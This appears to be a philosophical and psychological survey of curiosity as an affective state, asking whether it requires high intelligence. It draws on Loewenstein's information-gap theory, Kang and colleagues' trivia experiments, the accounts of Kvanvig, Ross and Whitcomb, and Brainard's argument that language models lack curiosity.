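# Curiosity as an affective state, and whether it requires high intelligence

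## What curiosity is and why intelligence comes into it

Curiosity is the state of wanting to find something out. It is directed at a thing, place, event or question, and it moves whoever has it to investigate. Getting the information satisfies it, at least for a while. Aristotle thought that all people by nature desire to know. Psychologists have since looked for something similar in rats, monkeys, octopuses and fruit flies, and some computer scientists have tried to build it into robots. People can easily assume that curiosity requires high intelligence because the first examples that come to mind are scientists and bright children.

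Two cases don't fit well with the assumption that curiosity requires high intelligence. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) recounts a 1925 observation that a rat returning to its cage after a day without food explores fresh bedding there before it eats. A chess program beats every human player, but nothing in its workings is directed at anything except winning the game. Of the two, only the rat looks curious, even though it could never learn chess.

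### The terms

People use the word "curious" for both a lasting disposition and a temporary state. Trait curiosity is a readiness to become curious, which is what a teacher means by calling a pupil a curious child. State curiosity is being curious about something now. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* (2024) reports that recent research has shifted its focus from the trait to the state. The state is also more basic, because the trait is a readiness to enter it.

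The philosopher Lani Watson offers a rough test for state curiosity. If someone turns down information about a subject when they would lose nothing by accepting it, it is generally a mistake to call them curious about it. Her example is a student who tells his professor that he is curious about something in the lecture but won't stay a few minutes to hear more, even though he has nowhere else to be. Brainard (2023) calls the test helpful in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, a philosophical paper on whether artificial intelligence can be creative. One attraction of the test is that it relies on what the student does rather than what he claims, so in principle one could try it on a rat.

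State curiosity seems to be an affective state, a category that includes emotions, moods, desires, pleasures and pains. An affective state makes something seem good or bad and moves whoever is in it to act. The positive or negative value it gives its object is called its valence. For example, fear gives a snake negative valence, and hunger gives bread positive valence. By contrast, believing that there is a snake in the next room does not, on its own, make the snake seem good or bad.

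Curiosity can feel pleasant or unpleasant. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) separate a deprivation motive (wanting to be rid of the uncertainty) from a discovery motive (wanting to learn something new), and argue that the feeling depends on which is stronger. People avoid spoilers because not knowing yet is part of the fun. People have also accepted mild electric shocks to learn the secret of a magic trick sooner, and presumably did not enjoy the wait. In both cases, the missing information seems worth having.

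Curiosity motivates inquiry, which here means any activity that tends to yield information, from sniffing a box to running an experiment. This is broader than the everyday meaning because limiting inquiry to creatures that can frame a question would rule out rats by definition, instead of leaving their curiosity open to investigation. Metacognition is more demanding, since it involves representing or monitoring one's own mental states, including one's own ignorance, as a person does when thinking "I have no idea how this works". Philosophers disagree about whether curiosity requires metacognition, and much of the dispute about curiosity in animals depends on the answer.

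Then there is the question of what the information is for. Information is instrumental when it can help its receiver obtain something else, such as food or a better bet. Non-instrumental information can't. Scientific American has a neat pair of cases: a child who asks why rainbows happen, having just seen one, is probably curious, while a child who asks because there is a science exam tomorrow probably isn't. (Nor, on the same account, is it curiosity to crave the result of a biopsy. That is closer to dread.)

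People are also curious about things that turn out to be useful. Someone can learn how locks work out of curiosity alone and be glad of it years later. Non-instrumental information is important mainly because it helps experimenters. If an animal gives something up for information it can't use, the hope of gain is a poor explanation of its behaviour. Even then, the inference that the animal is curious is shaky. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, consider a rhesus monkey that works at a colour task for the chance to look at its surroundings. The monkey may be curious, or it may expect the view to be useful, and an observer can't easily tell which.

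They respond by putting off the strict definition and treating curiosity as "a drive state for information", whatever the information is wanted for. *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity* defines it more strictly, as an intrinsic drive to obtain non-instrumental information. Whether curiosity requires high intelligence is an interesting question only under the strict definition. Under the loose one, almost any animal that searches for food counts as curious, so curiosity would require little intelligence.

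### Three starting points from psychology

Psychologists have long suspected that curiosity has a simpler and a more sophisticated form. William James, around 1900, described children's attraction to whatever is bright, vivid and startling, and thought that a more intellectual impulse towards scientific and philosophical knowledge took over later. Daniel Berlyne developed the lasting version of this idea. In *Curiosity and Exploration* (1966), he recalled that psychologists had mostly ignored exploratory behaviour until about fifteen years earlier, and that the first demonstrations of how common and strong it was had unsettled the prevailing theories of motivation. Those theories explained behaviour by the pursuit of physical gratification and the avoidance of physical harm, which fits exploration badly. Exploration appears too early in life for an animal to have learned that it leads to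 food, and animals sometimes attend to new and complex things when doing so is dangerous, or when they are hungry or thirsty.

Berlyne called what such animals have perceptual curiosity, a drive towards new stimulation that fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. Epistemic curiosity aims at acquiring knowledge. Nagel reads him as saying that humans have both kinds and other animals have only the perceptual kind. Kidd and Hayden put it more softly, saying that epistemic curiosity applies "predominantly" to humans. Both versions seem to make epistemic curiosity mainly or wholly human, which comes close to saying that it requires a human sort of mind.

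Nagel suspects that Berlyne reserved curiosity aimed at knowledge for people largely because he defined knowledge as information stored in "ideational structures". If a rat's learned layout of a maze counts as knowledge, then the rat's exploring may be aimed at knowledge too, and the distinction no longer separates people from other animals. Berlyne also distinguished specific curiosity (wanting a particular piece of information) from diversive curiosity (wanting stimulation of some sort, as when bored), and he did not reserve either kind for people. Standard examples are monkeys that keep working at a mechanical puzzle for no reward, which show specific curiosity, and rats that prefer the unfamiliar part of a maze, which show diversive curiosity.

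In the most influential modern theory, set out in *The psychology of curiosity*, the economist George Loewenstein (1994) interprets curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly and goes with impulsive behaviour, and why satisfying it is often disappointing, all of which earlier accounts had overlooked. A later paper in the same tradition, *The demand for and avoidance of information*, describes the gaps as specific unanswered questions that capture attention, and notes that people make real sacrifices to close them even when the answers have no practical use.

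The gap is between what a person knows and what they want to know, and both can change. Learning a little about a subject increases what they want to know by more than it adds to what they know, so the gap grows at first. With further learning it shrinks, and curiosity declines. Appetite is similar, in that the first mouthful increases hunger and the rest of the meal reduces it. The theory therefore predicts that people will be most curious about things they half know.

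Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009) tested that prediction in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*. They scanned the brains of 19 students at the California Institute of Technology while showing each of them 40 trivia questions. For each question, the student silently guessed the answer, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%. The question then appeared again, followed by the answer.

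If P is the student's confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1, then P(1 − P) measures how uncertain they are that the guess is right. It is zero at both ends and highest at P = 0.5. Curiosity correlated with it at r = .44, and for three quarters of the students the estimated peak fell between 45% and 55% confidence. The equation that Kang and colleagues fitted to the ratings is

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P),

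where curiosity is in standard deviations from each student's own average. A little arithmetic puts the top of the curve at about 46% confidence, roughly half a standard deviation above average. Curiosity is about half a standard deviation below average at zero confidence and nearly 0.9 below at complete confidence.

A student who has no idea of the answer is quite certain that their guess is wrong, so P(1 − P) is close to zero even though they have as much to learn as anyone. Their low curiosity therefore can't be due to a lack of things to learn. Explaining it also requires the idea, from Loewenstein's theory, that people who know almost nothing about a subject haven't yet become interested in it.

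In brain scans, activity in the left caudate, a region that earlier studies had tied to the anticipation of reward, was higher for questions that made students more curious. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that heightened attention might produce the same pattern, and students could report curiosity without giving anything up, so a further experiment tested whether they would sacrifice tokens or time for answers. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on 50 answers, while another 20 had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for each answer or skip it. In both versions, students were more likely to spend tokens or wait when they were more curious, and this held individually for 28 of the 30. Each additional standard deviation of curiosity was associated with 3.7 more seconds of waiting. In a separate memory test, 12 students returned after 11 to 16 days. Among the questions they had first guessed wrong, they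 best remembered the answers they had been most curious about.

This is good evidence that curiosity works like an appetite in people, at least when they are curious about a trivia answer. It doesn't help much with the question of intelligence, because every subject was a student at a highly selective university and the method depends on subjects reporting how sure they are, which takes metacognition. Loewenstein's phrase about perceiving a gap in one's knowledge also sounds like metacognition. Trivia questions can't show whether curiosity itself requires metacognition or only this way of measuring it does.

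### Where intelligence comes in

In the rest of this report, "high intelligence" means the ability to reason, plan and solve varied problems at or above the level of an ordinary adult human. The chess program doesn't qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing. It still gives us reason not to assume that great skill comes with curiosity, but it can't by itself show that something can be highly intelligent without being curious. Large language models are a stronger candidate for high intelligence, since they write code, compose sonnets and answer questions about nearly anything.

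High intelligence in this sense goes far beyond the minimal capacities that every learner has, which are some perception, some memory, and some expectation about what comes next that events can confirm or contradict. Nagel holds that the most basic form of learning is correcting wrong predictions, which an animal can do without being able to reflect. Kidd and Hayden describe an even simpler case, a roundworm with 302 neurons that searches for food in a way that also gathers information about where food is, though they note that researchers don't usually call this curiosity. Curiosity requires some cognitive equipment, and the dispute is about whether it requires anything like that of an adult human.

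Brainard thinks curiosity does not require high intelligence, though she argues this only briefly. Her paper's main claim is that creativity requires curiosity, and that the language models publicly available in the summer of 2023, since superseded, lacked curiosity. She argues that the basic capacity for curiosity does not seem to reflect high intelligence, because it can consist in unreflectively looking to see what is around the corner, and other animals also gather information this way. Human curiosity therefore does not appear to come from high intelligence, so in her view it is no surprise that AI models have not become curious merely by becoming more intelligent.

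High intelligence is *necessary* for curiosity if no creature without it could be curious, and *sufficient* if anything that had it would be curious as a result. It could be one without being the other. A single clear case of a curious animal of modest intelligence would show that high intelligence isn't necessary, and a single highly intelligent system with no curiosity would show that it isn't sufficient. Even if it is neither, intelligence might still make curiosity more likely or widen the range of things a creature can be curious about.

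## Curiosity as a basic affective state: Kvanvig and Ross

Whether an animal of modest intelligence can be curious depends partly on the animal and partly on the definition of curiosity. Defining it as a wish to improve one's own state of knowledge is enough to rule out most animals. The philosophers Jonathan Kvanvig and Lewis Ross define curiosity in a way that requires very little, and Brainard draws on both when she argues that curiosity doesn't reflect high intelligence.

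### Curiosity without the concept of knowledge

In the sixth chapter of *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig denies that curiosity is a desire to know. He came to the topic by asking why knowledge is better than mere true belief. One answer is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake because people are naturally curious and curiosity is a desire to know. Whitcomb quotes Kvanvig's argument against this view of curiosity at length in *Curiosity was framed* (2010) to attack it.

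The argument starts from small children and animals. They explore and seem curious, but they may well have no concept of knowledge. To want to *know* what is in a box, under that description, a rat would need some idea of what knowing is. Truth is a simpler concept than knowledge, so a desire for truth would ask less of the rat, but Kvanvig thinks a creature can be curious without the concept of truth too. He therefore describes its aim without using either. For some claim p, the curious creature aims "to ascertain whether p or not-p". The rat is trying to settle whether there is food in the box, and its mind is on the box. It isn't also thinking about claims and whether they are true. (Whitcomb objects that ascertaining is a concept as well, and the rat presumably lacks that one too.)

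Kvanvig distinguishes the creature's point of view from that of a scientist studying it, who can use concepts the creature lacks. He asks which concepts the scientist would need to describe the creature's curiosity, and answers that curiosity aims at finding what the creature *perceives* as true. He treats curiosity as an appetite and looks at what makes it go away.

Suppose a traveller wonders what time it is and glances at a station clock. If the clock works, she comes to know the time. If it stopped exactly twelve hours ago, she gets the right time by luck, and most philosophers would deny that she knows it. If it stopped at some other moment, she forms a false belief. In all three cases she stops wondering. Kvanvig sees no reason to think that a mature science of curiosity, with descriptions as lawlike as the subject allows, would use the concept of knowledge.

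It is hard to predict what a mature science would need. Whitcomb points out that some psychologists and anthropologists already describe inquiry in terms of whether it reaches the truth. Scientists might need truth to explain why curiosity evolved, since an animal with false beliefs about where predators live is unlikely to survive long, but need only perceived truth to explain when a particular episode of curiosity ends.

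Kvanvig's (2013) *Curiosity and the response-dependent special value of understanding* later linked curiosity to the value of understanding. A property is response-dependent if things have it because of how people tend to react to them. For example, a joke is funny because it amuses people. Miščević's (2016) *Epistemic Value. Curiosity, Knowledge and Response-Dependence* explicitly states a view of this type, on which a cognitive state has epistemic value (the sort of value that true belief and knowledge have) if a normally or ideally curious thinker would want to reach it.

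On a view like this, understanding is valuable because it attracts curious creatures, so the attraction can't consist in their having already noticed that it is valuable. It therefore helps the view if curiosity can be unreflective, and Kvanvig thinks it can. In the passage Brainard quotes, he says curiosity may be no more than looking, for no particular reason, to see what is up the next street. He grants that people sometimes do this after deliberation, but says it might also be "the unreflective display of the typical condition of humans as information-gatherers".

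Brainard infers too quickly from this passage that curiosity doesn't require high intelligence. Kvanvig's sentence is about humans, and an ability can be unreflective and still require a lot of intelligence. Native speakers, for example, form grammatical sentences without reflection, but rats can't form them at all. The tourist who wanders up a side street isn't using much of her intelligence, but it doesn't follow that a creature without that intelligence could be in the same state. An account of curiosity that requires nothing a simple creature lacks would help Brainard, and Ross's account comes close to that.

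### Ross's characterisation, clause by clause

In *The Virtue of Curiosity* (2020), Ross examines when curiosity is a virtue, beginning with a description of the state. His main lesson from philosophy and psychology is that curiosity is an affective state directed at some object, that it "motivates inquiry in all sorts of creatures", and that it is satisfied by acquiring information, for example by gaining knowledge. Brainard calls this a definition, but Ross calls it rough, and this description works better as a list of curiosity's features than as a way to distinguish it from everything else.

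Ross thinks curiosity is affective in that it involves a distinctive feeling and a motivation to improve one's epistemic standing, meaning roughly what one knows or has good reason to believe. Merely being aware of one's ignorance is therefore not enough. Someone can be aware that they don't know how many bricks are in the wall opposite and not care at all. Working hard to find things out isn't always enough either. Ross describes Miles, who finds logic exercises frustrating but works through them because he thinks they will do him good intellectually. Miles is inquiring, and Ross thinks his motive is admirable, but he isn't curious.

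Curiosity, as Ross describes it, also has an object. A bored person wants something to happen, and nearly any novelty will do. Ross mentions in a footnote that Berlyne and some other psychologists call the drive for novel stimuli "diversive curiosity", but this drive fits Ross's description badly because it has no particular target. The description fits better when the bored person notices, as often happens, something specific like a locked cupboard and starts to wonder what is in it. Since Ross requires only "some object", the cupboard itself might be enough, and the creature needn't be able to put a question about it into words.

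Ross also holds that curiosity motivates inquiry. Suppose a train passenger wonders for a second who lives in a farmhouse, then thinks about lunch and does nothing to find out. If Ross's clause required actual investigation, her idle wonder wouldn't be curiosity, which seems too strict. It is more natural to require only some desire to find out, which may be too weak to get her out of her seat. But if she wouldn't even turn her head to read the family's name on the gate, she probably isn't curious by Watson's test, on which people who refuse free information generally aren't curious about it.

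A state with every other feature on Ross's list would still be curiosity if only humans had it, so the phrase "in all sorts of creatures" isn't a condition on curiosity. Ross adds it because he finds a consensus that curiosity is basic and widespread among animals. He cites the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who has argued that fairly simple creatures can be curious, and remarks that no appreciation of intellectual goods could plausibly explain the curiosity of a fieldmouse. Brainard quotes the characterisation to support the claim that humans aren't the only curious beings, but Ross only reports that others believe this and gives no independent evidence for it. If they turned out to be wrong, he could delete the phrase and keep the rest of the characterisation.

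Finally, information satisfies curiosity, which distinguishes it from hunger. A hungry rat searching a maze is in an affective state with an object (food), and it gathers information as it goes. If it finds the food behind a glass panel that it can't open, it has all the information it was looking for but is as hungry as before.

The rat may also have a more limited desire, though, to find out where the food is, which the discovery does satisfy. Ross gives a human example of the same difficulty. Your boss asks you to find out how many reams of paper are in the cupboard. You want the answer, so you count them, and then you no longer want it. Ross thinks you obviously need not have been curious about the paper. But your desire seems to meet every clause of his characterisation, at least if all desires count as affective states. He answers that curiosity typically arises from within, while other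 people can directly give us a desire to answer a question.

That is reasonable for typical cases, but it doesn't give a sharp boundary, since people often become curious about something because someone else brought it up. In the case of the paper, there is probably no interest in the number that would continue if the boss stopped caring about it. Brainard similarly complains that language models pursue nothing unless someone has told them to.

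Curiosity that arises from within can still depend on a person's other goals and loyalties. Ross imagines a Bond villain who wakes up desperate to find out whether 007 has fallen into his trap. The villain's desire to know comes from his plan to dominate the world, but it still counts as curiosity. Similarly, Ross is curious about a football score because he supports one of the teams, though he doesn't have to think about his loyalties before he starts wondering. His notion is looser than the strict definition of curiosity as an intrinsic drive for non-instrumental information, since the villain can use what he finds out. It does help with animals in one respect. A mouse's interest in new places may exist because it helped the mouse's ancestors find food, even if the mouse doesn't have food in mind when it explores.

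Ross admits in a note that it is a challenge to state the content of the desire that curiosity elicits in a way that fits the conceptual limits of the simple creatures that have it. The train passenger wants to know who lives in the farmhouse, but the fieldmouse can't want "to know what is behind the stone", under that description, if the mouse has no concept of knowing. This is the problem that Kvanvig started from. Ross sets it aside because it doesn't affect his question about virtue, but how little intelligence curiosity needs depends on the answer, which determines the concepts a curious animal must have.

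### Can false information satisfy curiosity?

A visitor wonders which city is the capital of Australia, and a friend confidently but wrongly tells her it is Sydney. She stops wondering. On Kvanvig's view, this sates her curiosity, since she now has something she perceives as true. Whitcomb would compare her to a hungry person who takes a pill that makes him feel nourished and so only seems to have satisfied his hunger.

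When the visitor learns that the capital is Canberra, she will agree that she hadn't found out after all, which favours Whitcomb. But she won't say that she had been curious about it all week without noticing, which favours Kvanvig. To "satisfy" curiosity seems to mean either ending the state or giving it what it was aiming at. A false answer can end curiosity. Whether it ever gives curiosity what it was aiming at depends on what that aim is, and Ross's word "information" doesn't settle that.

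The dispute makes little difference to how much intelligence curiosity requires. A rat fooled by a false scent stops sniffing, and perhaps it has failed to get what its curiosity was for. It can stop, and can fail in this way, without understanding the difference between a true and a false answer.

### Why the virtue asks for more than the state

After describing the state of curiosity, Ross turns to the trait. He follows the Aristotelian tradition, in which virtues are lasting traits of character that people cultivate and others rightly admire. A single episode of wondering about a farmhouse is neither lasting nor cultivated, so if curiosity is a virtue, it must be the trait.

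Ross concludes that a virtuously curious person must be discerning about questions, exacting about answers, and curious at the right times. This rules out the simpler view that the virtue is just a readiness to feel curious often and to act on it, in the way that an angry person is someone who often gets angry. Ross points out that people can be frequently curious and still be intellectually unimpressive. A person may be obsessed with football transfers. A student may wonder why the Weimar Republic suffered hyperinflation and be content to hear that it adopted imprudent economic policies. An academic may be so curious about new ideas that he never finishes a project.

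The virtue of curiosity also requires the right motive. Ross's scientist Clement reliably becomes curious about the latest controversies, but only because he has trained himself to do so for recognition and influence. When a rival solves a puzzle first, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in the answer. Ross thinks Clement is curious, though one might dispute this, but lacks the virtue because he doesn't value knowledge and understanding for themselves. Valuing them in this way doesn't require a theory of what makes them valuable. A hiker who wonders whether Ben Nevis is growing, and says when asked that he likes learning about nature, can meet the requirement.

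Even so, the virtue takes a good deal of judgement. A fieldmouse can't tell an important question from a trivial one, or see that an answer is shallow. People who associate curiosity with intelligence may well be thinking of the scientist's cultivated trait. If so, they could be right about the trait, but it wouldn't follow that the affective state requires intelligence.

### Two readings of "affective"

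The word "affective" can mean two things that normally go together in people. On the felt reading, curiosity is an experience, like an itch. On the functional reading, it is whatever state makes information valuable to a creature and so changes what the creature does, including what it will give up to get it. Ross doesn't choose between the two. He describes state curiosity as an "occurrent affective experience", which suggests the felt reading, but he also relies on animal research in which nearly all the evidence is about behaviour.

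The choice between the functional and felt readings matters a great deal for animals. On the functional reading, the rat's exploration of fresh bedding before eating, after a day without food, is some evidence of curiosity, and an experimenter can look for more by changing how hungry the rat is or how new the bedding is. On the felt reading, one would also have to know whether rats have experiences, and whether a particular sort of experience goes with exploring. Watching them explore can't settle that without further assumptions. Someone might be confident about rats but have no idea about fruit flies.

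The two readings differ more sharply over machines. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) built an agent that learns from rewards and is designed to show specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information. They illustrate the idea with a reader browsing a favourite bookshop for something new. Such a reader can finish a book, have no further use for it and still go back to the shop. Similarly, the agent pursues a particular target in the short term and over the longer term comes to prefer the situations that set off its curiosity. On the functional reading, the agent is at least a candidate for simple curiosity, though one can argue about whether the value it gives its targets is rich enough. On the felt reading, all of that could be true and the agent might still not be curious.

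Brainard's case against language models is ambiguous in the same way. She grants that they learn, and that in some sense they inherit preferences from the people who write their training text and shape their responses, but she denies that those preferences *matter* to them. If mattering is a feeling, no amount of information-seeking by a machine would answer her argument. If mattering depends on what drives the machine's behaviour, engineers could test her claim and perhaps make it false. The second interpretation fits her reasons better, since she points to the models' lack of any motivation of their own. It also makes her argument more useful, because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness.

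### Curiosity as an emotion

Some philosophers and psychologists not only call curiosity affective but classify it as an emotion. In *Curiosity and Pleasure*, Brady (2018) thinks there are good reasons to do so. In *Some Epistemic Roles for Curiosity*, Whitcomb (2018) is less committed, writing of "a desire or an emotion, perhaps", and notes that psychologists such as Paul Silvia group curiosity with confusion, surprise, awe and fascination as "knowledge emotions".

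The most detailed version comes from appraisal theory, on which an emotion begins with a quick, automatic evaluation of one's situation. This evaluation sets off bodily changes, an expression, a tendency to act and a conscious feeling. In fear, it might be that a dog is dangerous and hard to escape. In *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025) propose that a gap in someone's knowledge likewise makes them curious when it strikes them as new, relevant to them, and within their capacity to deal with. Psychologists call this capacity coping potential.

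They object to Loewenstein's information-gap theory because there are far too many gaps. If noticing one were enough to make people curious, they point out, encyclopedias would be addictive. They also give a good example of how the same gap can produce different emotions, depending on whether the person could cope with the answer. Someone who suspects a spouse of infidelity, and could leave or repair the marriage, may be curious to find out. If money makes divorce impossible, the same person may dread finding out and avoid the subject.

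As further evidence, people become more curious about an answer when an experimenter asks them to predict it first. Guessing gives them no new facts about the subject, so it is hard to see why it would change the size of the gap in their knowledge. Erdemli and colleagues suggest that guessing makes the answer more personally relevant, because people then want to know whether they were right. They say their account would be refuted if people were curious about gaps they regard as both irrelevant and beyond their ability to cope with.

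This theory explains why a creature is curious about one thing and indifferent to the next, which Ross leaves unexplained. Appraisals are supposed to be automatic, so the theory need not make curiosity more intellectual, even though it involves judging what is relevant to oneself and what one could cope with. An animal that investigates a strange object when it has an escape route, and backs away when it is cornered, behaves as if it had made a crude check of whether it could cope. Extending the theory to animals in this way is only a guess. Erdemli and colleagues discuss only curiosity about knowledge and leave open whether their model applies to perceptual curiosity, the kind that Berlyne attributed to other species.

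Calling curiosity an emotion also does not settle the choice between the felt and functional readings. On this theory, conscious feeling is one component of an emotion, alongside others that an observer can measure, such as wider pupils or a tendency to approach. Erdemli and colleagues also allow that some of the wanting may be unconscious. If a creature had every component except the feeling, one could call its state an incomplete emotion or not an emotion at all, and measuring the other components would not decide which.

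### Where curiosity and inquiry come apart

Ross's claim that curiosity motivates inquiry faces an odd counterexample. In *The Examined Life*, a draft paper on the value of inquiry, Friedman (2026) imagines a man called Chip who may be curious all day but never inquires into anything, because a brain implant detects when he becomes curious about a question and gives him the answer a moment later. When he wakes up in a hotel and wonders where he is, he learns the answer without getting out of bed or even searching his memory. The same happens when he wonders about the weather and whether an old friend will be at the conference.

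One reply is that motivation doesn't always lead to behaviour. Erdemli and colleagues mention that it is inappropriate to look something up on a phone at a funeral, however much one wants to. But the mourner is resisting an urge, whereas Chip has no urge to resist. A better reply is that Chip's curiosity *would* lead him to inquire if the answer didn't come. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it never breaks. Chip knows about his implant, so he might lie there for a while waiting for it to work again, but if it stayed broken he would presumably get up and look out of the window.

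One could also deny that Chip is curious, on the ground that a state lasting only a moment is at most the beginning of curiosity. Friedman uses "curiosity" very broadly, for the state anyone is in when a question arises for them, even if they want the answer only for some practical purpose. Someone with a narrower notion might not count Chip's questions about the weather as curiosity, but the problem would remain, because he could just as well be wondering about birds.

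If the reply about what Chip would do is right, Ross's clause still holds as a claim about what curiosity tends to produce, but a lack of exploration is weaker evidence of a lack of curiosity than it seems. Friedman contrasts Chip with a man she calls X, who has taken a drug that removes every wish to learn anything. Chip is full of curiosity and X has none, yet they would behave very similarly on a walk to the shops, because neither looks around to find anything out. To tell them apart, an observer would have to switch off Chip's implant. Similarly, an animal that ignores its surroundings may just know them already, so experimenters have to give it something unfamiliar.

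X wouldn't live long, because he doesn't look for cars before crossing the road or check why his flat smells of smoke. If we use Friedman's broad sense of curiosity, which includes wanting to know where the food is purely in order to eat it, it follows that every animal that has to find its way around must be curious, and so that curiosity requires very little intelligence. This doesn't follow if we use a narrower sense.

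The opposite worry is that Ross's account counts too many things as curious. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* describes an experiment in which the researcher Chalasani puts a millimetre-long roundworm on a large patch of its favourite bacteria, surrounded by potential mates. The worm leaves to look for something else, though nothing suggests there is anything better outside. Another example is a security camera that swivels towards movement and stops when the moving thing is in focus. Both the worm and the camera gather information, and the camera's information-gathering even has an object.

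The camera is the easier case. It gives up nothing to look, and it has no other aims that looking could compete with, so nothing seems good or bad to it even in the functional sense. Turning towards something isn't enough for curiosity in either the camera or X, who still turns his head at a loud bang although he has no interest in what caused it.

The worm is a harder case because it does give something up. Chalasani's explanation is that food might run out, so a tendency to keep looking is useful in the long run. That doesn't rule out curiosity in the worm, just as the usefulness of exploration to a mouse's ancestors doesn't rule it out in the mouse. But the worm doesn't seem to be leaving for anything in particular, which counts against its being curious. As Nautilus puts it, curiosity is "not just wanderlust". On Ross's account, curiosity must have an object and be satisfied by information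 about that object, and the worm's departure is evidence of neither. A worm that left its food for an unfamiliar smell, stayed until the smell was familiar and then went back to eating would be a much better candidate for curiosity.

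## Curiosity as a desire for knowledge

Kvanvig and Ross both avoid the obvious claim that a curious creature wants to know something. Many philosophers have made this claim in passing. Timothy Williamson calls curiosity a desire to know, while Richard Foley and Alvin Goldman describe it as a desire for true beliefs. When Whitcomb collected such remarks, the only arguments he knew of about the nature of curiosity were Kvanvig's, which opposed the view that it is a desire for knowledge.

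Most of the view's recent defenders deny that it rules out curious rats, but they give different reasons.

### Why nothing less than knowledge would do

Whitcomb compares curiosity with hunger. Hunger drives eating, which should stop when the body has had enough, just as curiosity drives inquiry, which should stop when you know. A pill that only makes a hungry man feel nourished does nothing to keep him alive, and it could satisfy his hunger only if hunger were a desire to *seem* nourished, which is hard to believe. Whitcomb therefore thinks a stopped clock can stop Kvanvig's traveller from wondering without giving her the knowledge she wanted.

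That answers Kvanvig but doesn't yet show that what she wanted was knowledge. To show this, Whitcomb turns to cases in which someone seems to stop inquiring too early or too late.

It sounds wrong to say "I know that it's raining, but I'm curious: is it raining?" Kvanvig's explanation is that good reasons for a belief also satisfy curiosity, and people who claim to know presumably have them. But it sounds fine to say "I have really good reason to believe it, but I don't know, and I'm curious," so good reasons don't seem to be enough to satisfy curiosity.

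Whitcomb also admits that he checks his alarm clock five or more times before going to sleep, even though he knows well before the fifth check that it works. This is like eating when already full. Late at night he makes the opposite mistake of stopping his inquiry too soon, when he assumes without looking at any schedule that the grocery store is open. He is sometimes right, but he never knows. If a true belief were enough to satisfy curiosity, he would have stopped inquiring at the right time on the nights when the store was open.

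One could reply that his only mistake is to believe something without good reason. To rule this out, Whitcomb imagines a ticket in an enormous lottery. The ticket is going to lose, and its owner is curious whether it will. The odds against it are as strong as the evidence for many scientific theories, so if she believed that it would lose, her belief would be true and justified. Yet although it would be silly for her to investigate further, it seems wrong for her to treat the question as settled before the draw. Whitcomb thinks this is because she doesn't know that the ticket will lose.

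If the stopped clock happens to show the right time, the traveller's belief is true and she has good reason for it, but she doesn't know the time either. Whitcomb's view implies that she is wrong to close the question. He accepts this, but says her mistake is excusable. He compares her to a driver who is doing 55 because an optical illusion made a 45 sign look like a 55. The driver is going too fast, but nobody would blame him. The owner of the lottery ticket has no such excuse, because she can tell that she doesn't know.

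These cases make it plausible that people ought to go on inquiring, or at least keep an open mind, until they know, but it is less clear that they show what curiosity is a desire for. Whitcomb also points out that scientists repeat experiments in different places with different people, which makes it less likely that they are right by luck. But scientists may do this because they have to convince other scientists. His examples are also all about people, whom we can criticise for making up their minds too soon. We don't criticise animals for this, so extending the view to them needs a different kind of argument.

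### Haziza's two claims

Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, divides the view into two claims that need separate support. The first is that curiosity is a desire. The second is that knowledge, and only knowledge, satisfies it.

In favour of the first claim, curiosity motivates people, comes in degrees, usually starts when they seem to lack something, and can end in frustration or satisfaction. Satisfying it is also rewarding. Haziza can't think of any state other than desire that has all these features. Anger has most of them, but he thinks nothing counts as satisfying it. (Revenge might be a counterexample.)

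The second claim needs careful wording because some questions have no single answer. Suppose Ann is curious where she can buy an Italian newspaper. Thousands of shops sell them, and she would be happy to hear about one or two, so it would be wrong to say that she wants to know *the* answer. Haziza says instead that she wants to know where she can buy an Italian newspaper. Other questions call for a complete list, such as who came to a party. Whitcomb assumes for simplicity that every question has a single answer. The difference matters a little for animals, since a rat that wonders how to get into a box can be satisfied with one way in.

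People often want to know things without being curious about them. A man who urgently needs his medication wants to know whether the nearest pharmacy is open, but he might truthfully say he isn't curious. Haziza therefore requires the desire to be *intrinsic*, that is, a desire for knowledge for its own sake. It must also be a desire to *come* to know, since people may want to keep the knowledge they have without being curious about it.

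Other desires can outweigh curiosity. In an example from Friedman, learning what is inside a box would kill you instantly. You might be very curious about the box and still, all things considered, not want to know. Haziza compares this to wanting a lot of chocolate while also wanting to avoid the calories. He finally defines curiosity as an intrinsic desire to come to know something, which other desires may outweigh. This definition is stricter than Ross's account, since it counts the Bond villain as curious only if part of him wants to know, for its own sake, whether his trap has worked.

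Haziza also draws evidence from the phrase "curious to". Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting. She sees it, and a few days later she wants to see it again because it gave her pleasure, but she is no longer curious to see it, because she knows what it looks like. One can say "I'm curious what Ann is doing, but I'm not curious to see what she's doing, just to know." It makes no sense to say "I'm curious what Ann is doing, but I'm not curious to know." People can also want to guess who won, or want to be sure who won, but it sounds wrong to say that they are curious to guess or curious to be sure.

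This is good evidence that English speakers link curiosity with knowledge, and Haziza finds the same construction in French and Hebrew. It is weaker evidence about the state itself, since speakers can misclassify what they talk about, as English speakers did when they called whales fish. If psychologists found a state in rats that worked like human curiosity but aimed at something slightly different, the grammar of "curious" would be little reason to call it something else.

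### İnan and awareness of ignorance

The philosopher İlhan İnan thinks that human curiosity usually involves something more reflective than a desire for knowledge. In his main example, from *Curiosity and Ignorance* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2016), Sherlock Holmes examines a body, forms the description "the murderer of Smith", and realises that he doesn't know whom it refers to. İnan calls a description "inostensible" when its user doesn't know what it refers to.

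To be curious, a person has to be interested as well as aware of their ignorance. Someone may see a headline about the head of UEFA, European football's governing body, realise they don't know who that is, and turn the page. But İnan thinks that in the overwhelming majority of cases, people are curious because they are aware that they don't know something.

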